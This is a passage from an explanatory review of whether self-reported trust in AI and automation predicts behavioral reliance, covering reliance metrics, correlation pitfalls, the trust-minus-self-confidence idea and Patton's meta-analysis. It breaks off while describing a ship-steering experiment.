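# Do Trust Questionnaires Predict Whether People Rely on AI?

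## What trust scores and reliance measures record

To study how far people go along with a machine, researchers can ask people how much they trust it or record what they do with it. Asking takes little effort and fits almost any task. In many studies of AI assistants, researchers therefore use a questionnaire and treat the resulting trust score as a guide to whether people will take the AI's advice.

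The habit predates today's AI and comes from research on automation such as autopilots, factory controllers and alarms, where misplaced trust had visible consequences. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, used both cases to introduce a theory of how trust shapes the use of machines, and researchers still use its definitions.

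### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behavior

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable, meaning they could lose something if the agent fails. The agent can be a person or a machine. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See objected that defining trust this way confuses it with other influences on behavior, such as workload and self-confidence.

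Their alternative is a chain taken from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system ("it was right last week") shape an attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behavior if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behavior. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. They therefore claim that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. This means that people tend to rely more on systems they trust, but it leaves open how strong the tendency is.

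Reliance, in the broad sense, means acting on a system's output or letting the system do a task. Some human-factors researchers call this "dependence", because alarm specialists use "reliance" only for leaving a system alone while it is silent. These specialists use "compliance" for acting when the alarm sounds.

Researchers often blur the line between attitude and behavior. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) separate attitudinal measures (questionnaires) from behavioral ones (records of what people did). In one experiment they cite, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the researchers defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction. Explanations raised that percentage. In another, people studied an algorithm for university admissions, and the researchers measured trust with a survey scale.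 Explanations did not change the scores. These results don't contradict each other, because the first experiment measured behavior and the second measured attitude.

Some researchers still report reliance as trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, write that participants trusted AI advisors more than human ones, by 83% to 65%. Those percentages measure how often participants followed the advisor, not how they rated the advisor.

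### What people answer, and when

Most trust questionnaires consist of statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) gives sample items from twelve such questionnaires. A widely used 12-item scale for automation includes "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive"; researchers reverse the scoring of the second before adding up the total. A 19-item questionnaire includes the more direct "I trust the system", but also "I was able to understand why things happened", which measures understanding at least as much as trust.

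Everett and colleagues accept some of this mixing as unavoidable. Rating a system as reliable means judging its trustworthiness, and that judgment is hard to separate from trust itself. Still, two people can get the same total score when one believes that the system works and the other believes that its makers mean well.

Many researchers write their own trust questions instead of using published scales. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) reviewed the field in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* and found that questions written for the study at hand were the most common measure, often a single item on how much the person trusts the system. A "trust score" can therefore be an average over dozens of ratings or a single slider rating.

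The timing varies as much as the wording:

- Before the task, people can report only a general inclination to trust machines, or an expectation based on what someone has told them about this one.
- During the task, researchers usually settle for one short question and repeat it. Some ask only whether trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since the last time. Each question interrupts the work.
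- After the task there is room for a long questionnaire, but people must then answer from memory. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, participants rated their trust on a 7-point scale in an exit survey, along with ten other impressions.

### How researchers measure reliance

The common behavioral measures are all fractions, and most run from 0 to 1. The examples in the table are invented.

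| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | alarms or recommendations acted on ÷ alarms or recommendations given | A nurse responds to 18 of 20 alarms: 0.90 |
| Agreement | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 79 of 100 final answers match: 0.79 |
| Switch rate | changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement | 9 changes in 30 disagreements: 0.30 |
| Weight of advice | (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate) | Initial estimate 40, advice 60, final estimate 50: 0.5 |
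| Delegation rate | tasks handed to the AI ÷ tasks the person could have handed over | A clerk passes on 12 of 40 forms: 0.30 |
| Time with automation engaged | time in automatic mode ÷ total time | 15 minutes of a 20-minute drive: 0.75 |
| Verification rate | outputs checked before use ÷ outputs received | A reader looks up the source for 6 of 20 answers: 0.30 |

Agreement and switch rate need the most care because they can differ widely for the same person. Suppose someone answers 100 questions, then sees the AI's answers. The two already agree on 70 questions, and the person changes to the AI's answer on 9 of the other 30. Agreement is 79% and the switch rate is 30%. If the person had never looked at the AI's answers, agreement would still be 70%, because it includes questions on which the person gave the same answer unaided. The switch rate excludes those questions and would fall to zero.

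Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, call switching the stricter measure for this reason, and their data show that the choice of measure can change the result. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, saw a model's prediction, and chose between the two. In one comparison of 27 participants, some also saw how confident the model was, some saw an explanation, and some saw neither. This extra information had a statistically significant effect on switching (p = .028) but not on agreement in the same trials (p = .537).

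Switching also has drawbacks. It requires a first answer given without help, so a study that shows the AI's advice from the start cannot measure it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. It also leaves little data on people who mostly agree with the AI, because only their initial disagreements can be analyzed. The denominator is not standard either. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch fraction as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice, which, read literally, gives 9% in the example above, not 30%. Neither agreement nor switching shows whether the person was right to follow the AI, so that requires separate measures of appropriate reliance.

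Weight of advice measures reliance for numerical estimates, as the switch rate does for choices, but it also captures partial movement toward the advice. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. The measure therefore excludes these cases, just as the switch rate excludes initial agreements.

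Delegation and time engaged are suitable measures of reliance on systems that do the task themselves. In half of their conditions, Zhang and colleagues had people decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction. They regard this as a harder test of trust than accepting visible advice, because the person cannot judge whether the answer looks sensible. Time engaged is a cruder measure than delegation, because someone who leaves the automatic mode on for a whole drive may be watching the road closely or not at all.

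Kohn and colleagues treat double-checking as a sign of distrust, so a valid trust score should correlate negatively with verification and positively with the other reliance measures. But a person who looks up a source, finds that it supports the AI, and accepts the answer raises both the verification rate and the agreement rate.

A stated intention, such as "I would follow this recommendation", is a self-report, not a measure of behavior. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), on AI-mediated financial advice, recommends measuring trust and reliance separately and, where possible, supplementing stated intentions with records of whether people accept, reject or verify the advice.

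### Correlation and variance explained

With a trust score and a reliance measure for each person, researchers usually compute the correlation coefficient, r. They express each trust score as a distance from the average, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), and do the same for the behavior. They then multiply the two distances for each person and average the products:

r = average of (standardized trust × standardized reliance)

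The correlation between trust scores and reliance ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive if people with above-average trust tend to rely on the AI more than average. It is near zero if trust and reliance have no linear relationship, though they may still be related in another way.

Squaring the correlation, r, gives the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in behavior that is associated with variation in the score. A correlation of 0.50 corresponds to 25%, and 0.30 to 9%. "Explained" is a statistical term here and does not imply causation.

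In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026), trust in the AI correlated with following its recommendation at r = 0.425, which the researchers call moderate. Trust scores therefore accounted for about 18% of the variance in following. But within separate conditions of the experiment, the researchers also report negative correlations between trust and agreement, −0.35 in two conditions and −0.17 (not statistically significant) in another. Pooled and separate correlations can have opposite signs when the groups with higher average trust also have higher average agreement. If that happened here, the pooled correlation would be a poor guide to people who all use the same version of the system.

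Averaging can also inflate a correlation. For example, if people rate their trust from 0 to 10, equally often at each level, and their switch rate rises linearly from 30% at a rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, the eleven average switch rates correlate perfectly with the ratings (r = 1). But people who give the same rating still make different choices, so the correlation between a rating and a single choice is only about 0.25, and ratings explain about 6% of the variance in choices.

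*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching. The study grouped all participants' choices by trust level and correlated the levels with the switch rate at each. These correlations show that average switching rises with trust, but not that a trust rating predicts individual decisions nearly that accurately.

### Prediction and the order of measurement

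A trust score has predictive validity if it forecasts behavior that researchers observe later, and concurrent validity if it matches behavior measured at about the same time. Many studies leave the questionnaire to the end, so they can test concurrent validity at most.

A questionnaire filled in after the task cannot strictly predict what happened during it. By then the person has seen the system work, and perhaps fail, and their own behavior can shape the score. Someone who followed the advice and did well may rate the system highly because of that success. Someone else may notice having accepted nearly everything and conclude "I must have trusted it". Jones and colleagues, for example, had participants discuss five questions with an advisor and rate it only in an exit survey. In some of the experiments, participants had already learned after every conversation whether their answer was correct.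 Ratings gathered that way can show whether attitudes and behavior are related, but not whether attitudes measured beforehand would have predicted the behavior.

Everett and colleagues list predictive validity among the checks for only three of the twelve scales in their table. They list only a selection of checks, so the true number may be higher. The three do not include the 12-item automation scale, which Kohn and colleagues found is the published trust questionnaire that researchers use most.

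### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A single correlation across participants, like the 0.425 in the fact-checking experiment, shows whether people who report more trust also rely more. Because it compares different people, a positive correlation helps identify likely heavy users. It does not show that raising someone's trust would change what that person does.

Some studies alter the AI and compare groups to see whether trust ratings and reliance both change. Jones and colleagues made their advisor right all of the time, half of the time or never, and recorded how often it persuaded people and how they rated it afterwards. A better advisor could raise both average ratings and average reliance even if, within each group, the people who rated it highest were no more likely to follow it. A new interface may also change what people do without changing their ratings.

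Testing whether a person's trust rating predicts their next choice requires repeated ratings from the same person. For example, Ana might always rate her trust at 8 and follow eight suggestions in ten, while Ben always rates his at 4 and follows four in ten. The ratings distinguish Ana from Ben, but because Ana's rating never changes, it can't be used to predict which two suggestions she will refuse.

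Srinivasan and Thomason designed their study around this last question. Each participant worked through 30 problems, which were science questions or, for a group of doctors, medical diagnoses. On each problem, the participant answered alone, saw a simulated AI's prediction, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and then rated the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with the participant's choice on the *next* problem, so the score comes before the behavior but need not cause it. A doctor who has just seen the AI misdiagnose a patient may lower the rating and also reject the next suggestion because of the same error.

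Their analysis also pools all the participants, and they acknowledge that a user with generally low trust will supply more of the low-trust cases than other users. The correlations therefore mix differences between people like Ana and Ben with changes in one person's trust. To separate the two, an analyst would have to compare each rating with that person's average.

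## Reasons trust scores and behavior may not match

Lee and See describe a feedback loop between trust and reliance, which is a good reason to expect trust scores to track reliance closely. People who distrust a system leave it off, so they see little of what it can do and gain no reason to trust it more, while people who use it come to trust it more if it works well. A small difference in initial trust can therefore grow until one operator runs everything automatically and another runs everything by hand.

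Reliance might also raise trust more directly. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines, suggested in 1989 that we want to trust the things we depend on. With either process, the heaviest users should have the highest trust scores.

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) argued that mental workload and risk, as well as trust, influence whether people use automation. They considered use hard to predict because these factors interact and people differ widely. Even a strong link between trust and use can also look weak when researchers ask the wrong question or observe too few choices.

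### What else decides whether people rely on a system

Some factors change people's behavior without changing their trust. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites several from a 2015 review by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, including time pressure, the effort of using the system and the available alternatives. Someone may trust a route planner completely but not bother to enter an address for a five-minute trip.

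Hoff and Bashir also say that trust and reliance should be less closely related when people aren't free to choose whether to use a system, or when they find it hard to judge how much the system helps. For example, a clerk whose employer requires a piece of software will use it regardless of how much they trust it. If every clerk must use it all the time, reliance doesn't vary, so its correlation with trust can't be calculated.

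A heavier workload can increase reliance without increasing trust. In most of the studies Patton reviews, as tasks became harder, people relied more on an aid that was always present. Patton's explanation is that an overloaded operator may have to depend on the aid to keep up.

People may also check a system they trust when an error could do serious harm. A pharmacist, for example, might trust a dosing program and still recalculate a dose that could kill. Conversely, people can rely on a system without trusting it. Lee and See note that operators sometimes let a system run to learn how it behaves, even at the expense of good performance.

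In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators complete four trials of a simulated flight task in which four subtasks could be automated. One questionnaire measured their general inclination to trust automation, and another, given after each trial, measured their trust in this system. Neither predicted how they used the automation. The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was higher, and they handed over some subtasks, such as tracking, more readily than others.

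The sample is too small to show that trust had no effect. If the true correlation across people were 0.30, only about one in five samples of 17 people would produce a statistically significant result. Repeated trials with each person help somewhat, but the correlation is still across only 17 people.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Self-confidence, here a person's belief that they can do the task without the machine, has received the most attention as an alternative to trust in explaining reliance. The idea comes from John Lee and Neville Moray, who studied operators of a simulated pasteurization plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the 1992 version, in which participants controlled two pumps and a heater and could set each to manual or automatic. They ran the plant for 60 trials over three days, and the researchers made a pump fail on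 two of them.

In 1994 Lee and Moray proposed that operators compare their trust in the automatic controller with their confidence in their own control, and use the automation when their trust is greater. If one operator rates trust at 8 and self-confidence at 9, and another rates them at 5 and 3, the first would stay in manual control and the second would switch to automatic, even though the first reports more trust.

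A study of a car navigation aid, which Lee and See review, supports the idea. The aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

Patton tested the idea in three experiments. All of them let people switch an aid on or off after trying the task both ways.

The first experiment began with 155 undergraduates, who matched barcodes while also dispatching trucks as the trucks filled with packages. The aid flashed a message when a truck was ready, and was right about 86% of the time. Each participant made two choices about the aid, one for an easy version of the barcode task and one for a hard version. After each choice block, they answered four questions about trust and one about self-confidence.

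People who never chose the aid trusted it less than the others did, while those who chose it once and those who chose it twice reported similar trust. But the gap between self-confidence and trust in the aid was widest among people who never chose it, narrower among those who chose it once, and narrowest among those who chose it twice.

People gave these ratings after making their choices, so the ratings cannot show that the gap between self-confidence and trust caused the choices. People who had first practiced by hand chose the aid more often than people who had first practiced with it (65% against 51%), yet the average gap was almost the same in both groups, which the theory does not easily explain.

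In the second experiment, 50 people searched for a hostile ship among 5 to 20 others moving around a screen. The aid highlighted suspicious ships. Average accuracy was 43% with the aid and 26% without it. Each person then made eight choices about whether to use it. The correlation with use was 0.25 for trust and 0.27 for trust minus self-confidence. Neither correlation was statistically significant, though Patton counts the second as support for the theory. With 50 people, a correlation of 0.27 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.5.

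Participants' accuracy without the aid was unrelated to their use of it (r = 0.007). They learned only whether each answer was right, so they may have found it hard to tell how much the aid improved their results. Hoff and Bashir expect a weak link between trust and reliance when people have this difficulty.

The third experiment used the same task with 2, 15 or 28 other ships and kept data from 86 people. The averages below come from the blocks in which they could choose. Ratings run from 1 to 5.

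| Number of other ships | Used the aid | Trust | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 3.20 | 3.31 |
| 15 | 78% | 3.28 | 2.37 |
| 28 | 83% | 3.49 | 2.17 |

Participants used the aid much more with 15 ships than with 2, but their trust in it barely changed, while their self-confidence fell by almost a full point. Across all the choice blocks, use correlated with trust at 0.12, with self-confidence at −0.28, and with trust minus self-confidence at 0.32. Trust alone therefore accounted for about 1% of the variance in use, and trust minus self-confidence accounted for about 10%.

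Self-confidence looks like a much better predictor than trust in these overall figures, but they combine easy and hard blocks. When the task got harder, people became less confident and used the aid more, which strengthens the correlation for self-confidence. In the 15-ship blocks alone, trust and self-confidence were about equally weak predictors, at 0.16 and −0.18. The difference between trust and self-confidence was a stronger predictor, at 0.31. This result is better evidence for Lee and Moray's idea than the overall figures are, because the number of ships was constant.

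The idea also implies a limit on how well trust scores alone can predict reliance. In the second experiment, the correlation between trust and the difference between trust and self-confidence was 0.48. Even if that difference had completely determined who used the aid, trust alone would have explained only 23% of the variance in use.

The result may not extend to many uses of AI. Patton's participants decided whether to switch an aid on, whereas many users of AI see its advice automatically and decide only whether to accept it. Patton cites a 2019 experiment by Rebecca Wiczorek and Joachim Meyer in which the aid was always present and reliance was related to trust but not to self-confidence.

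### A general question and a specific act

Ajzen and Fishbein, whose chain from belief to behavior underlies Lee and See's theory, also explained why many attitudes fail to predict behavior. Under their compatibility principle, an attitude predicts an act best when the question measuring the attitude specifies the same target, action, context and time as the act, so a general attitude predicts any one act poorly.

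In a classic 1979 study, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked women about their attitudes toward birth control and recorded two years later whether they had used the contraceptive pill. Among the same women, attitudes toward birth control in general correlated with pill use at only 0.08, while attitudes toward using the pill during the next two years correlated with it at 0.57.

Broad attitudes predict broad patterns of behavior better than they predict single acts. In a 1974 study, Fishbein and Ajzen compared people's attitudes toward religion with 100 religious behaviors that the same people reported. The average correlation was about 0.14 with a single behavior and over 0.60 with the total across all 100.

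Most trust questionnaires are fairly general. The four questions that Patton borrowed from Lee and Moray include "Overall, how much do you trust the system?" and one about faith in the system's ability to cope with future states. The behavior was whether people switched on an aid for the next search. A question that matched this behavior more closely would be "How much do you trust this aid to find the hostile ship among 15 others?"

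People can also trust one part of a system more than another. Lee and See report that when one automatic controller in a simulated plant failed, operators lost trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. A single question about "the system" would miss such differences. For example, if an AI assistant drafts letters well but cites sources badly, a user could sensibly give it a middling trust score while accepting every letter and rejecting every citation.

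Patton's third experiment included a limited test of whether questions that match the behavior more closely predict it better. One statement, "The automation is better than me at this task", named the task and compared the automation with the respondent. Agreement with it correlated with use at 0.17, compared with 0.12 for the trust scale. Combining it with the reversed statement, "I am better than the automation at this task", raised the correlation to 0.24. The better-matched questions predicted use better than the trust scale did, but the improvement was much smaller than in the birth control study.

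### Noise, few choices and narrow samples

Any measure contains some noise. A participant misreads an item, clicks at random or has a bad morning. Reliability is the share of the variance in a measure that reflects stable differences between people and not noise. It runs from 0 to 1. (This is a different use of the word from the reliability of an aid, which means how often it is right.)

Noise makes a correlation smaller than it would otherwise be, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, its size follows from a simple formula:

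observed r = true r × √(reliability of score × reliability of behavior)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.50, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90, and the behavioral measure has a reliability of 0.50. The observed correlation would be 0.50 × √(0.90 × 0.50), or about 0.34. Trust would appear to explain 11% of the variance in reliance, when the true figure is 25%.

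A good questionnaire can have a reliability of about 0.90. Patton's four-item trust scale scored 0.87 on Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability based on how well the items agree. Measures of behavior are often less reliable because people make so few choices. A single decision to accept or reject advice depends on the case, a lapse of attention or a whim, so an average over many decisions better measures how much a person tends to rely on advice.

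The next table shows how much this matters. It assumes a true correlation of 0.50, a questionnaire reliability of 0.90, and a correlation of 0.10 between two choices by the same person.

| Choices per person | Reliability of behavior | Observed r | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 11% |
| 40 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 18% |

The link between trust and reliance is equally strong in every row. Each person made two choices in Patton's first experiment and eight in the second, so neither experiment could have shown the full strength of such a link. Averaging one person's choices removes noise from that person's record, whereas averaging over everyone who gave the same rating hides real differences between people.

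Researchers can estimate the true correlation between trust and reliance by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The corrected figure is useful for testing a theory. It doesn't help a company forecast one decision from one questionnaire, because the questionnaire score and the decision still contain all their measurement error.

Subtracting self-confidence from trust also produces a score that contains the noise of both ratings, a problem Patton discusses. In the second experiment, the two ratings correlated at 0.32. If each had a reliability of 0.80 and their variances were equal, the difference would have a reliability of only about 0.71.

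A narrow sample can weaken a correlation even when the measures are perfect, a problem statisticians call restricted range. Suppose trust and reliance correlate at 0.50 in the whole population, but a study recruits people whose trust scores vary only half as much. If the underlying relationship is the same in both groups, the correlation in the study will be about 0.28.

Studies of AI can easily leave out the people whose behavior a trust score would predict best. A survey of an assistant's regular users, for example, misses those who distrusted it and never signed up. Patton similarly points out that a person with no trust in a self-driving car may never turn the system on. In the experiments, everyone had to try the aid before choosing.

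Behavior can also vary little between people. In Patton's 28-ship condition, most participants used the aid nearly all the time, so Patton advises caution about the correlation there.

### When one questionnaire supplies both numbers

Some studies can overstate the link between trust and reliance because they measure both in the same questionnaire. They ask people how much they trust a system, then how much they rely on it or would rely on it. The two answers can agree just because some people choose high numbers for everything and many like to sound consistent.

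Suppose such habits account for 20% of the variance in each answer, and the other 80% reflects real trust and real reliance, which correlate at 0.30. The observed correlation would be 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20, or 0.44. The variance explained would rise from 9% to 19%, even though people's behavior would be the same.

Questions about trust and questions about reliance can also overlap in wording. One of Lee and Moray's trust questions is to what extent "you count on the system to do its job". A person who then rates the statement "I rely on the system" is answering nearly the same question.

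Ranes and colleagues found that aviators' general inclination to trust automation predicted their trust in the specific system, but neither was detectably related to what the aviators did. If the study had measured reliance with a third questionnaire instead of recording behavior, it might well have reported a link. This is a reason to be wary of studies that measure reliance only by questionnaire.

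### How large a correlation to expect

Psychologists have debated for decades how well attitudes predict behavior. In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed studies that compared the two and found that the correlations were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. In 1995 Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies and found a higher average correlation of 0.38, which means attitudes explained about 14% of the variance in behavior. The birth control study shows that a question closely matched to the behavior can predict it even better.

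Research on trust between people gives a closer comparison. In a trust game, one player receives money and may send some of it to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much to return. Sending money pays off only if the stranger is trustworthy, so economists treat it as a behavioral measure of trust.

Survey answers predict behavior in the trust game inconsistently. Edward Glaeser and colleagues reported in 2000 that standard questions about trusting other people did little to predict how much money Harvard students sent. The answers better predicted how much students returned, a measure of trustworthiness. Ernst Fehr and colleagues later found that, in a broader German sample, questions about trusting strangers predicted how much people sent but not how much they returned. The usual survey question asks about "most people", while the game involves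 one stranger and one sum of money, so under the compatibility principle we would expect the answers to predict behavior poorly.

A correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 would be unsurprising when a study uses a general trust questionnaire and observes only a handful of choices. Patton's pooled figure for automation studies, about 0.15, is in this range. A correlation closer to 0.4 is a reasonable hope when the question names the system and the task, people are free to choose, and the researchers observe many choices. Correlations above 0.6 would be unusual enough to justify checking whether trust and reliance were measured with the same questionnaire, or whether the correlation was calculated from group averages.

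### Two constructs or one link measured badly

A weak correlation between trust scores and reliance could therefore mean that people often rely on systems for reasons that have little to do with trust. If so, better questionnaires will help only a little, and researchers should measure workload, self-confidence and freedom to choose. But trust may strongly shape reliance, with the effect hidden by vague questions, few choices and narrow samples. In that case, researchers should improve the measures first.

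Several kinds of data would help to separate them:

- **Reliability of the behavior.** Researchers can compare each person's reliance on odd-numbered and even-numbered trials. If an observed correlation is 0.15 and both measures have reliabilities of 0.90, the corrected value is still only 0.17, and noise is no excuse. If the behavior has a reliability of 0.20, the corrected value is 0.35.
- **General and specific questions put to the same people.** A large advantage for the specific question, as in the birth control study, would favor the second reading.
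- **Changes in circumstances.** Researchers could randomly vary workload or the effort of using the system. If reliance shifts while well-measured trust stays put, other influences are at work.
- **People who refuse the system.** Including them would show how much of the weakness comes from restricted range.

In the 15-ship blocks of Patton's data, trust correlated with use at 0.16, while trust minus self-confidence correlated with use at 0.31. Both correlations use the same record of behavior, so noise in that record would have weakened them by the same proportion and can't explain why the second is about twice the first. Noise in the trust ratings can't explain it either, because trust minus self-confidence includes that noise plus the noise in the self-confidence ratings.

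Subtracting self-confidence from trust could have improved the correlation with use for either of two reasons. People may compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves, as Lee and Moray proposed. Or some people may rate everything highly, and subtraction may remove this habit, which raises both scores but is unrelated to use. A researcher could check by also asking participants to rate something irrelevant, such as a weather forecast, and subtracting that rating from trust. If this improved the correlation just as much, the explanation would be how people use rating scales. If only subtracting self-confidence improved it, the case for a real comparison would be much stronger.

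## Whether people who report more trust follow the advice more

People who report more trust in a machine tend to use it somewhat more, but in most studies the link is weak. The broadest evidence comes from a review that Patton first wrote as the opening chapter of the 2023 dissertation that also contains the barcode and ship-search experiments. Patton and Wickens then published a version in the journal *Ergonomics* as *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024). Both versions use "dependence" to mean reliance in the broad sense.

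The article concludes that the average correlation across people is "quite low" and that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. The dissertation lists the individual correlations, so readers can check how well they support such a conclusion.

### How Patton chose the studies

Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the field's main annual conference for papers on trust and either dependence, compliance or reliance. Patton included only peer-reviewed studies in which researchers recorded both people's reported trust and their behavior. The studies could use any trust questionnaire, at any point. The behavior could be switching the automation on or agreeing with it. Patton left out papers that reported only how accurate people were with the machine's help, because accuracy does not show whether they followed it.

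Fourteen papers compared trust and dependence in general, four varied workload, and six varied how reliable the machine was. Patton omitted many others because they did not report enough statistics.

Such gaps can bias an average, since researchers are more likely to report a correlation when it is statistically significant. Patton points to one case in which Wiczorek and Meyer reported a correlation of 0.31 between trust and accepting an aid's silence, but gave no figure for the correlation between trust and acting on its alarms, which was not significant. The average includes the first correlation but not the second, so it may be slightly too high.

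### What the 25 correlations add up to

The dissertation's table contains 25 correlations between trust and dependence, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. Patton reports a mean of 0.15, so trust accounts for about 2% of the variance in dependence. At that correlation, if both measures follow a bell curve, someone with above-average trust has about a 55% chance of also being above average in dependence, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

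The exact mean depends on how one calculates it. Patton describes 0.15 as a weighted average, but the plain mean of the 25 figures is about 0.145, and weighting each by its number of participants gives about 0.165. The dissertation's discussion gives 0.13. The choice makes little difference, because each value implies that trust explains 2% to 3% of the variance.

A bigger problem is that the 25 correlations come from only ten papers, and some are based on the same people. Five come from a 2020 paper by Chien and colleagues, and these make up half of the total weight when correlations are weighted by sample size. Two of the five have samples of 360 people and the other three have samples of 120, so the smaller samples may be the larger one split three ways.

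Six more correlations come from one study of airport screeners, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*. Two cover all the relevant X-ray images, and the other four cover subsets of them. The dissertation lists those four as coming from 98 people, but only 59 screeners rated their trust. Without the four subset correlations, the plain mean rises to about 0.17 and the weighted mean to about 0.20.

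Some of the samples are very small. The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from six people in a 1996 study by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray. If each person contributed one data point, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.24 to 0.97. The same paper reports a correlation of −0.16, again from six people. Three other negative correlations, each around −0.2, come from 18 operators in Lee and Moray's 1992 pasteurization study. An unweighted mean gives each of these correlations as much weight as one from 360 people.

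Small samples also make correlations vary widely by chance. With samples of these sizes, chance alone would produce roughly half of the variance among the 25 correlations, or slightly more, so it may explain much of their range from −0.23 to 0.71.

Averaging the correlations within each of the ten papers, then averaging the ten results, keeps any paper from counting several times. This gives about 0.23, or 5% of the variance, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.38. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, summarize the 2024 article as finding no significant correlation across people, but the dissertation's table fits a weak positive link better than no link.

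### Trust and watching the machine

Patton also separately averaged correlations between trust and monitoring, meaning how much people look at the automation or at the raw data behind it. The mean is −0.31, so people who trust the automation more tend to monitor less, and trust accounts for about 10% of the variance in monitoring. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioral measure of trust, partly because researchers can record eye movements without interrupting the work.

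The evidence for this is thin because the mean is based on three correlations from two papers. Two (−0.25 and −0.27) come from a 2016 paper by Hergeth and colleagues, which had 35 participants. One is for a general disposition to trust and the other for trust in the situation. In a sample of that size, a correlation of −0.27 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.55 to slightly above zero. The third correlation (−0.41) comes from Muir and Moray's six participants.

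The mean also depends on leaving out a fourth study. In a 2012 experiment by Pak and colleagues, 45 people could click to reveal more information before they accepted or rejected the automation's suggestion. People who trusted it more clicked more (r = 0.35). Including this study weakens the mean to −0.14. Patton excluded it because clicking and reading take effort, whereas a glance takes almost none. The distinction is reasonable, but the excluded study had the largest sample of the four and the opposite result.

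Two experiments in the workload section of Patton's review give another reason to be cautious about treating fewer glances at an automated task as a sign of growing trust. Zhang and Yang (2017) found that people looked at the automated task less when their workload rose, although their trust had not changed. Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) found that people under a higher workload looked at the automated task less and also trusted it less.

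### What happens when the machine gets more reliable

Average trust and average dependence can change together even when the correlation across people is low. In the dissertation's six papers on reliability, the two averages rose and fell together, but Patton could not calculate how closely because the papers gave too few figures. In their 2024 article, Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability increased trust ratings about twice as fast as dependence. Pharmer and colleagues describe the same result in terms of effect sizes, which express a change relative to the usual spread of scores. For example, if a better aid raised trust by 0.8 standard deviations, it would raise dependence by only about 0.4.

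A company that improves its system and sees a jump in trust ratings should therefore expect a smaller jump in use. One possible reason is the wording of the questionnaires. The 12-item automation scale includes "The system is reliable", so people are rating almost directly what the experimenters changed. Use also depends on factors such as workload and self-confidence.

Trust ratings do not always respond more than behavior does. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analyzed data from 80 people who judged whether an image contained more blue or orange squares. After answering, they saw an aid's answer and could switch to it. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

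The switch rate drifted up in the first group and down in the second. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between the groups was. Participants rated their trust every ten images, and these ratings did not change detectably in either group.

Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked enough feedback to judge how they were doing. That would not explain how people's behavior could follow changes in accuracy they had not noticed. Perhaps people feel less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. An accurate aid disagrees mostly with wrong answers, so people would switch more often even if their trust in the aid stayed the same.

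### High correlations among students steering a ship

Pharmer and colleagues found correlations much higher than the review's average. They had psychology students steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with advice from an aid called Caskade. In each of 40 scenarios, Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student then had eight seconds to choose a maneuver. The student then received a score based on how safe and efficient the maneuver was and whether it obeyed the rules of the sea. In the first experiment, 28 of the 32 recommendations to turn were correct. In the second, 24 were correct, and half of the students also saw how confident Caskade was.

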